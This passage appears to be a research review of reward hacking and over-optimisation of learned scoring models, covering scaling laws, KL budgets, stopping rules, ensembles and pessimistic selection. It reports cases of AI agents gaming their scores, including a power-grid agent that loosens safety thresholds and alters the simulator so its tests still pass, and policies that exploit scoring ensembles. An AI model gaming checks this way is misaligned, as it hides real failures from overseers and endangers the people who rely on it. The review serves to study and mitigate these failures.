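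The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. The second is that which outcomes the agent can reach is unrelated to which ones are good.

The paper first proves its theorem for a simple case, which the following numbers illustrate. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a true value of 1, and the rest have a true value of 0. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and the agent can reach only one group. Nobody knows which one when the designers write the score, so the score has to work for all of them. The agent then picks the highest-scoring outcome in the reachable group. If the score contains no information about true value, that outcome is safe only 0.1% of the time. To do better whichever group is reachable, the score must contain information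 about each of the million groups.

The theorem then limits how often the agent can reach a safe outcome:

| Information in the score about true value | Chance of a safe outcome, at most |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.24% |
| 100,000 bits | 2.9% |
| 4 million bits | 50% |
| 8.5 million bits | 90% |

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with an uninformed policy, one chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might change the world so much that people could not live in it.

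If an uninformed policy is safe 90% of the time, a capable agent needs a score with at least 8.5 million bits of information to match it. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so learning the score from comparisons alone would take at least 8.5 million of them. A scoring model built from a language model starts with some of this information, because human writing reveals a great deal about what people want. Marklund and colleagues assume rather than prove that uninformed policies are safe, and this assumption is more plausible for a robot that falls over than for a trained chatbot.

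They also apply the argument to an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score rewards reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The designers could patch this failure once they saw it, but the researchers think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

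Marklund and colleagues probably overstate how much information a safe score requires for such an agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that a safe score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But their theorem depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one completely. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, picking one out takes about ten bits, however long its full description is.

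The independence assumption is a bigger weakness, because real scoring models generalise. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into cells whose members all have the same true value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, since a cell of similar outcomes may be no easier to reach than any one of them. That seems doubtful for broad cells. An agent that cannot produce one exact record of next year's grid operations may still be able to keep the power on in almost every case. If the agent could always reach one broad cell, the requirement in the example would fall from 8.5 million bits to 8.5 bits. The argument is most convincing where small differences between outcomes matter and no broad category is reliably safe.

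Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law, about a limited search that starts from the best uninformed policies and applies exponential weighting. However few bits the designers can supply, some score using no more than that many bits will improve on those policies at some search strength, provided only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

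So little information is enough because, by the covariance rule, a weak search needs only a score that covaries positively with true value across the starting policies. Even a very crude score can do this. The theorem shows that a suitable score and search strength exist, but not how to find them.

### From the theorems to an actual search

A score is hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, but a search won't necessarily make that change. In the three-action table, for example, the score is hackable, but exponential weighting never lowers true value, however strong it becomes. The score and the true value rank the three actions in the same order, so their covariance stays positive until all the weight is on C, the best action. Best-of-n never lowers true value here either. Neither method makes the harmful switch from the coin toss to B.

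Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this gap, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also treats an excellent policy with a low score the same as a bad policy with a high score, although the first is usually harmless because the search is unlikely to find it. *Correlated Proxies* proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. This definition applies to scores that correlate with true value, and counts such a score as hackable only if its highest-scoring policy is worse than the starting policy. By this definition, the score in the table is not hackable.

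*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often true value falls as search gets stronger. The experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids and random decision problems, and imperfect scores made by blending the true reward with a second, randomly drawn one. True value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on the mix of worlds and scores chosen, and it counts any drop from the peak, even one that leaves the policy better than it was at the start. Most of the imperfect scores caused no such drop, even when the search was close to full strength.

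Their geometric explanation accounts for both results. At first, the search can move in whatever direction raises the score fastest, which usually raises true value too if the two are positively related. Eventually it reaches the limits of what any policy can do and has to move along them. The directions still open to it may raise the score but lower true value.

Real training algorithms also don't search everywhere equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that the starting policy's probabilities affect which errors matter. If a bad output has a mediocre score but starts out more likely than the best output, training can stall near it. Training that stalls there may never reach the outputs whose scores are most wrong, but it also misses the best ones.

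Defenders of the pessimistic view reply that all these protections weaken as search improves. If the starting policy produces a badly overrated output once in a million samples, best-of-100 will almost never find it. A search with a million samples has a 63% chance of finding it, and one with ten million is almost certain to. Skalse and colleagues add that engineers can't predict a search's path well enough to rely on it missing something. They mention a simulated running robot that broke the simulator when it discovered how to cartwheel and far exceeded previous performance.

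The error also doesn't have to be large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the score is correct everywhere except at a stepping stone on the way to a goal, where it gives a twentieth of the goal's reward. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so the policy with the highest average score stays at the stepping stone forever.

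This reply is right that stronger search finds more overrated outputs, but such search also finds more good ones. In the Gaussian example, the winner kept improving as the number of candidates grew, even though half of its score was error. Whether a very strong search does harm depends on whether the highest scores come mostly from true value or from rare, very large errors. The theorems don't settle this for any particular learned score, and designers usually don't know which is the case.

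All these results also assume that nobody corrects the score during the search. Skalse and colleagues conclude that because almost every imperfect score is hackable, designers who want to prevent harm must restrict the available policies, control the search, or stop optimising a score altogether.

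## The view that the search can be stopped in time

Controlling the search may be enough on its own. In Gans's example, a moderate search raised the average true value before a stronger one lowered it, so an engineer who stopped at the right moment would have kept the gain. Several researchers argue that true value in real searches also rises to a peak and then falls along a smooth curve, and that engineers can work out where to stop if the curve is regular enough.

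### A large model in the place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI ran the founding experiment for this view in 2022 and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracing the curve takes many judgements, because researchers have to measure true value again each time the search gets stronger. They therefore used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, and defined its output as the true value.

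This large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller scoring models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then searched with each small model, using best-of-n or PPO, and graded the results with the large one. In most runs, the policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, which means any positive score is a gain over that policy.

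As the search got stronger, the small model's score rose while the large model's score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the large model's score well. In both, d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α determines how fast true value rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, not from a theory, so the best evidence for them is a prediction made in advance. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the search up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula still fitted.

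Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the scoring model, so engineers could estimate the curve for a large scoring model from a few small ones. Larger scoring models had a smaller β. More training data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the scoring models barely beat chance. The size of the policy made little difference to where the peak lay. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than the smaller one, but peaked at almost the same KL distance.

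The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the large model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, scored at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about potholes, scored at 0.55. An engineer who chooses n from the average curve will therefore stop too early on some questions and too late on others.

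### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the gain is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

Dividing the distance d and the gain by their values at each formula's peak removes α and β. If x is the rescaled distance, the rescaled gain is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

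| d, relative to the peak | KL distance, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | 9 | −300% | −30% |

The last row supports the pessimists, because past a certain distance the policy is worse than at the start, and under either formula the loss then grows without limit. But both curves are fairly flat near the top, so an engineer doesn't have to find the peak exactly. With the invented constants α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, best-of-n peaks at about 147 samples, and any n between 7 and 22,000 gives at least three-quarters of the peak gain.

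Stopping at the wrong distance sacrifices less of the possible gain in reinforcement learning, but the peak is harder to predict because its distance grows exponentially with α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak lies at a KL distance of 7.4 nats. If β is 0.4, it lies at 20. Stopping at 7.4 nats when the peak is at 20 would still achieve 91% of the possible gain, while stopping at 20 when the peak is at 7.4 would achieve 82%.

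A KL budget worked out for best-of-n or reinforcement learning doesn't carry over to the other, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance to reach the same true value. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, since each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Its square root, d, is therefore roughly proportional to training time, so a run 50% longer than the ideal one would keep about 89% of the gain.

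### What a KL penalty adds

In Gao and colleagues' runs, adding the usual penalty on KL distance raised the small model's score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the large model's score. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as ending the training early would have. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

This evidence suggests that a penalty is another way to stop the search. Lambert describes researchers working out how to use a "KL budget", and *Catastrophic Goodhart* mentions that engineers often adjust the penalty during training to keep the distance near a target. Limiting the distance protects true value only if distance is a reasonable indicator of damage, and it isn't when very large score errors are common enough.

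Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some recent teams have dropped the penalty where a fixed rule, such as a check on the answer to a maths problem, supplies the score. Ackermann and colleagues also got better results by discouraging steep gradients during training than by using the penalty. This steers the policy away from narrow spikes in the score, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot.

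### How much search a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of training comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule for the gain itself. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The proof uses a simplified model with a large pool of possible answers, whose true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant, and whoever chose the pairs to compare did not know which prompts would come up.

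The KL budget sets one cap on the gain. The starting policy picks answers without knowing their true values, so the values of its picks follow the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how far an average can shift when a distribution moves by K nats. For any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The gain therefore grows at most in proportion to d, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. Best-of-n with an error-free score comes close to this upper bound. For 100 samples the bound is 2.69 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 normal draws averages 2.51.

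The data set another cap. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining answers from the average. Only the compared answers can therefore give an expected gain, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. Even a search that knew all their true values could do no better than pick the highest, which limits the gain to

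gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Both caps apply at once, so the gain can't exceed the lower one. To show that a search can get near them, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which ranks them. The search draws a random subset of the relevant ones, small enough to stay within the KL budget, and takes the highest-ranked. For a fixed p and a large M, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

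The following figures assume that p is 1% and σ is 1.

| Comparisons (M) | KL budget at which the caps meet (nats) | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.87 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.17 |

A hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 45%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many samples, since each increase adds 2.3 nats.

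This rule is a better guide to how the budget should grow than to how large it should be. The fraction p is an idealisation that nobody can measure from a real dataset. Even when p is known, the theory leaves a wide range of possible budgets. In the last row of the table the caps meet at 8.7 nats, but in the construction used in the proof the data already set the limit at about 2 nats.

The law also does not predict a decline. The score in the proof is the best estimate that the data allow, and with such a score, more search never reduces the gain, which levels off. Real scoring models make worse errors, and those errors cause the decline. An engineer can use the law to estimate when more search becomes pointless, but the point at which it becomes harmful depends on the particular score.

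In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter scoring model supplied the true values. Aouad and colleagues trained scoring models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the larger model's comparisons, covering up to 1,000 prompts. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true value that any n up to 8,192 would have reached. With the smallest scoring model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80% for one in √M and 57% for a straight line in M.

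Exponential weighting gave similar results to best-of-n. For the two larger scoring models, √(log M) fitted slightly but significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. When random noise changed a third of the labels, the fit for the smallest model fell to about 95%, and log M then fitted marginally better.

This is good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but much weaker evidence for the square root, because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where it rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The experiment also did not test the rule for choosing K, because Aouad and colleagues used the true values to locate each peak.

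### The curve in other kinds of training

Some methods train the policy on the comparisons without a separate scoring model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

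The policy's win rate in comparisons rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Many runs with a weak penalty did best after only a quarter of one pass through the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in the square root of KL distance fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and fall without determining the exact shape of the curve.

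The hump is surprising because there is no search for answers that a scoring model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues explain it by pointing out that different policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for answer 1 over answer 2 and one vote the other way. A policy that gives answers 1 and 2 half the time each minimizes the training loss, but so does a policy that always gives answer 3, which nobody has judged.

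More recent experiments show the limits of the curve's regularity. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using a language model to judge pairs of them. A separate, larger judge provided the reference ratings. When the training judge reasoned before judging, the reference ratings peaked near step 130 for a policy with 8 billion parameters and near step 320 for one with 4 billion. For two smaller policies, they peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. Stopping the 4-billion-parameter policy at step 130, when the largest policy peaked, would have ended its training less than halfway to its own peak.

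With judges that gave only a verdict, policies lost less than half as much between their peak and the end of the run. Several of the best policies were still near their peak when training stopped. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected where the peak fell, but they measured KL distance and Raychev and colleagues counted steps, so the two results need not conflict. Raychev and colleagues' KL records were too heavily processed to show whether the peaks would fall at the same KL distance.

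Their runs also show that too much caution can limit how much a policy improves. Among five penalty strengths, the weakest led to a peak reference rating of about 1,120, while the strongest never reached 400. Stopping somewhat early loses little because the curve is flat near its peak, but the policies trained with the strongest penalty had barely changed from the initial policy.

### A stopping rule based on the size of the error

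Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometric account of why true value falls. The rule requires a limit on how wrong the score can be, but it doesn't require measuring true value during the search.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, like a cut gem. The learned score and the true value each correspond to a direction in this space, and a policy rates higher on either measure the further it lies in that measure's direction. The angle θ between the two directions measures the score's error. When θ is zero, the score ranks all policies correctly.

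True value can start to fall once the search reaches a face and has to slide along it, at some angle φ to the learned direction. The true direction may lean away by a further θ, and in that worst case true value rises only if φ and θ add up to less than 90 degrees. Since a move at angle φ raises the score at cos φ times the steepest possible rate, the condition for going on is

rate at which the score rises / steepest possible rate > sin θ

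The search should stop when the ratio drops below sin θ. If θ is at most 10 degrees, the search can continue until the score rises at 17% of the steepest rate. The threshold is 50% for 30 degrees and 87% for 60 degrees, so a less accurate score requires an earlier stop. Karwowski and colleagues study a search that always raises the score as fast as it can. The ratio only declines along the path of this search, so there is no reason to resume it after stopping.

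In the simulated worlds, the rule prevented every fall in true value, though in four out of five experiments there would have been no fall without it. The policies lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world, because the rule stops the search as soon as any true value compatible with θ would start to fall, when most of the others would still be rising.

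If the real angle is larger than the assumed θ, the policy can end up as bad as it would with no stopping rule. Setting θ too large only makes the search stop sooner. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method where avoiding a fall in true value is essential, and suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of true value.

### Whether anyone can see the peak

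The main objection to this view is that the learned score keeps rising after true performance peaks, so an engineer who sees only that score can't tell when to stop. Gao and colleagues needed the large model's scores to fit α and β, and Rafailov and colleagues needed GPT-4's verdicts. The geometric rule requires a trustworthy bound on the error. Without a reference evaluation or such a bound, an engineer knows that a peak probably exists but not where it is.

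*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests the substitutes in a simulated computing service that runs many training jobs. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, true quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it kept rising. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the declining jobs. Stopping every job at a fixed point cut short about two-thirds of the healthy ones.

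Zhang and colleagues' own rule evaluates each job after every 15% of its length, stops it after two falls in a row and keeps the best version so far. It caught 99% of the declining jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. This was a favourable case, because they built the rise and fall into the simulation. The figures still support defenders of stopping, who can reply that finding the peak takes far fewer reference evaluations than using them to run the search would.

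Checking at intervals of 15% means about six checks per run. If people judged 500 outputs at each check, they would make 3,000 judgements, less than 5% of the 65,536 outputs that one round of the search described earlier sends to the scoring model. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages from two checks would have a standard error of about 0.06. The checks would miss a smaller fall, but the curve is flat near its peak, so missing it would lose little true value.

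For best-of-n and exponential weighting, a single batch of evaluations can be enough to find where to stop. Khalaf and colleagues draw outputs from the starting policy, record the learned score and true value of each, and calculate what every n or temperature would have yielded. This works because neither method changes the starting policy, so a stronger search only reweights the same outputs. In their tests with trained scoring models, the procedure found the peak in true value when there was one. When the score conflicted with true value throughout, the procedure selected no search.

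The batch has to be large compared with n. With 1,000 outputs, the top scorer supplies 63% of the estimate for n = 1,000, so the estimate depends mostly on one judgement. Engineers also have to repeat the calibration for each new score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied exponential weighting to models that control robots, and no single temperature was best on both of its measures under every type of score error. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes and begins to produce outputs that the original batch lacks, so one calibration can't cover a whole run.

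An automatic warning sign might reduce the need for judges. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports on training that stopped when a built-in detector signalled over-optimisation. The resulting policies beat those trained with the same kind of standard score and a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the comparison, so a reference evaluation was still needed to show that the detector had stopped training at the right point.

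The reply therefore holds where designers can run occasional reference evaluations and have reason to trust them. Whether they can trust them is less certain when a model replaces human evaluators. If no one can measure true value, a regular curve doesn't help designers decide when to stop.

Stopping also doesn't improve the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a search confined to a smaller KL distance still maximises the same flawed score. Among the four drawer plans, exponential weighting stopped at the best temperature gives an average true value of 1.47. Plan C has a true value of 3, but no temperature makes the search favour it over plan D, because the score ranks plan D higher.

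## The view that the search should discount scores it has reason to doubt

Stopping the search early doesn't correct the score, so some researchers propose adjusting the scores before comparing candidates. They subtract an allowance for error from each score, and the allowance is larger when the score is less certain. This approach, called pessimism, works when the overrated candidates are also the ones with less certain scores.

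Suppose candidate A has a mean score of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and candidate B has a mean score of 8 with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary search picks A. If the search subtracts one standard deviation from each mean, A drops to 6 and B to 7, so it picks B. The size of the discount matters, because subtracting only half a standard deviation leaves A ahead by 8 to 7.5.

The same rule solves the game with the ten boxes of gold coins. If the noise on the unreliable labels varies evenly between −20 and +20, its standard deviation is about 11.5. Subtracting that from the label of 60 leaves 48.5, so the player takes the box accurately labelled 50.

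A gambler who believed both estimates would still take A, which has the higher expected value. But B has the better guarantee. If neither score is off by more than its allowance, B is worth at least 7, while A might be worth only 6.

This guarantee extends to any number of candidates. With ordinary selection, the winner can fall short of the best candidate by the sum of their allowances, and a strong search tends to find winners with large errors. With pessimistic selection, the winner can fall short by at most twice the best candidate's allowance. The winner's true value is at least its lowered score, which is at least the best candidate's lowered score. The best candidate's lowered score is in turn at most twice its allowance below its true value. A badly overrated output therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee if its allowance is large enough to cover its error.

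*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this rule to best-of-n. The allowance has to be small for answers that the starting policy typically gives and large for unusual ones, and it is hard to find a number that meets both conditions.

### Several scoring models instead of one

Such a number usually comes from an ensemble, a group of scoring models that engineers train on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting values of some parameters and the order of the training examples. Where the comparisons don't determine the right score, the models tend to disagree, and engineers treat the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

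Scoring models trained on the same data can disagree by a large amount. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten such models. On each of four test sets, the variance of their ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since two models whose scores differ by a constant still rank every answer in the same order.

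Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, first tested ensembles against over-optimisation in chatbot training. They copied the design of Gao and colleagues. A scoring model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true values. They trained five small scoring models on its preferences and, in half of the experiments, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. The search used the mean of the five scores, the lowest of the five, or the mean minus a multiple of their variance.

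In best-of-n searches with n up to 12,500, all three rules ended with a true value up to about 30% higher than a single scoring model did. With the flipped labels, the improvement reached about 75%, and the mean still over-optimised but the two cautious rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single scoring model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final true value. When the search used the mean with noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial size during training. With the variance penalty, it grew by only 20%. This suggests that the search using the mean favoured answers the models disagreed on, and that the variance penalty discouraged this.

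Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula:

lowered score = −temperature × log(average of exp(−score / temperature))

The temperature is the strength of the KL penalty. At a high temperature the formula gives the mean of the ensemble's scores, and near zero it gives the lowest score. When the models disagree only slightly, the result is close to the mean minus the variance divided by twice the temperature. In the table, two scoring models give A scores of 14 and 6, and B scores of 9 and 7, which match the means and uncertainties above.

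| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 8 | A |
| Lowest score | 6 | 7 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 7.5 | B |
| Formula at temperature 10 | 9.2 | 8.0 | A |
| Formula at temperature 1 | 6.7 | 7.6 | B |

At a temperature of 1, the variance rule is supposed to approximate the formula, but it gives A a score of 2, lower than either model's score. The approximation fails when the models' disagreement is large compared with the temperature, and the variance rule is then far more cautious than the formula.

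### Mistakes that every scoring model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, two months after Coste and colleagues, using human-labelled data. They suspected that scoring models built on the same language model would make the same mistakes, so they trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. They then trained five scoring models per task from each language model, which gave 25 for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a language model with ensembles whose members did not.

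The more varied ensembles did better. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n picked the summaries, and a larger scoring model compared each one with a summary from the starting policy. Summaries picked using a single scoring model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one language model and 90% for an ensemble of separately pretrained models. Taking the simple mean of an ensemble's scores usually worked as well as the cautious rules, or nearly as well.

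Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and some policies learned to exploit even the varied ensembles. In the dialogue data, about 8% of the answers were lists, both among those people preferred and among those they rejected. After training on the mean of five scores, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Policies trained to write factually accurate summaries learned to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that far from the training data, all the models in an ensemble may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their scores agree and the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty is low.

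Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the ensemble's scores alone can reveal a shared error. If every model rates padded answers 2 points too high, the scores are exactly what they would be if padding really made answers 2 points better. Adding models doesn't help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that an ensemble with a shared bias leads the search to the policy that is best according to the biased average.

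Partly shared errors also reduce the benefit of averaging. If the errors of J models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then the mean of their scores is only as accurate as the mean of this many independent models:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four existing scoring models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because they measured each model's error against another learned judge, and they show that noise in such a judge looks like an error that the whole panel shares.

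They also compared ways of combining five scoring models on 120 school maths problems, with 32 answers to each. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing answers by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 of them, compared with 13 for a rule that penalised uncertainty and 9 for a single scoring model. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage from penalising uncertainty.

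*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the assumption behind all such methods, that the expected size of the score's error stays below a limit that rises with the measured uncertainty. Singha's method uses disagreement among human annotators as well as among models, and it cut exploitation by up to 93.6% in small simulated worlds. But the annotators were simulated too, so the result doesn't show that real annotators disagree where a score is wrong.

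### Pessimistic selection without an ensemble

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) base the discount on how far the policy moves from the starting policy. They assume that the score has a root-mean-square error of ε on the starting policy's outputs, which guarantees less about the score's accuracy the further the search moves from that policy.

They first show why best-of-n can fail. Its worst-case loss relative to a good policy has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/n because larger samples are more likely to include a good output. The other grows as ε√n because larger samples are also more likely to include a badly overrated output. Engineers can only adjust n, so reducing one part increases the other.

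Their algorithm adds a second setting. It draws n outputs, scores them and gives each a weight of

weight = (score − threshold) / temperature

or zero if the score is below the threshold. It chooses the threshold so that the weights average 1. It then goes through a batch of outputs, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The weights rise in a straight line with the score, whereas exponential weighting multiplies them. A rare output with a very high score therefore gains much less.

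With the right temperature and enough samples, the loss is at most a constant times ε × √(1 + chi-squared distance), where the distance is measured from the starting policy to the good policy. Apart from the constant, no method that only samples and scores outputs can guarantee a smaller loss. Best-of-n can have a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the ideal n. If true values lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.001, the best-of-n loss is about 0.01, compared with 0.001 under the first bound, ignoring constants and the distance.

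Drawing more samples doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it is only a lower bound, so true value can still fall towards it if the search starts above it. Setting the ideal temperature also requires knowing ε and the distance to the good policy, and engineers usually know neither.

The pessimistic algorithm's measured gains were modest. Huang and colleagues tested one language model with four scoring models on three sets of questions, drawing 8,192 answers per question. With the weakest scoring model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. Best-of-n was slightly ahead in four of the 12 combinations, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic algorithm, which used the best temperature for each combination, while best-of-n had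 to use all 8,192 answers. The researchers suspect that the gains were small because every answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal in that case.

### How much error a search can withstand

Bakshi and Bose sharpen the inequality behind this guarantee and turn it into a rule for when to stop. Each of a planner's N plans starts with an equal weight, and the search multiplies each weight by a factor w. These factors average 1. The promised gain is the rise in the average learned score, and the true gain is the rise in the average true value. Because the learned score is true value plus error,

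promised gain − true gain = average of (w − 1) × score error

Since w − 1 averages zero, subtracting the average error from every plan's error changes nothing. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of w − 1 is the square root of the chi-squared distance, so

promised gain − true gain ≤ error spread × √(chi-squared distance)

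where the error spread is the standard deviation of the score error across the plans. The two sides are equal when the score overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight, so no smaller bound holds for every possible error.

The error spread across the four drawer plans is 1.09. Best-of-4 puts all the weight on plan D, at a chi-squared distance of 3, so the bound is 1.89. The predicted gain was 1.50 and the true gain was −0.25, a gap of 1.75, which is close to the largest that errors of this size could cause.

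A planner that knows only the error spread can therefore guarantee

guaranteed gain = promised gain − error spread × √(chi-squared distance)

At the weights that make this as large as possible, shifting a little weight from one plan to another can't improve it. The shift changes the promised gain in proportion to the difference between the plans' scores. It changes the subtracted term in proportion to the difference between their factors w, times the error spread divided by √(chi-squared distance). These two effects must cancel for every pair of plans that keep some weight, so w has to rise in a straight line with the score. That gives the same weights as Huang and colleagues' algorithm, at the temperature where

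temperature × √(chi-squared distance) = error spread

The left side falls as the search gets stronger, and the planner can calculate it from its own weights. The planner should stop searching when the two sides are equal.

For the four drawer plans, the rule stops at a temperature of 1.44. Plan A gets no weight, and plans B, C and D get weights of 0.16, 0.33 and 0.51. The average true value rises from 1.25 to 1.67, a gain of 0.42, although the guaranteed gain is only 0.02. Exponential weighting reached only 1.47 at its best temperature.

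The guarantee is so small because the learned scores themselves have a standard deviation of only 1.12, barely more than the error spread. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality also limits the promised gain, to the score's own spread times √(chi-squared distance). Hence

guaranteed gain ≤ (score spread − error spread) × √(chi-squared distance)

Once the error spread reaches the score's spread, the right side is zero or negative, and not searching gives the best guarantee. All the plans could then be equally good, and error could account for every difference between their scores.

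Very strong search has weak guarantees even with a good score. Picking the best of 256 plans gives a √(chi-squared distance) of about 16. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top score is about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The planner can then guarantee a gain only if the spread of the errors is less than about 18% of the spread of the scores.

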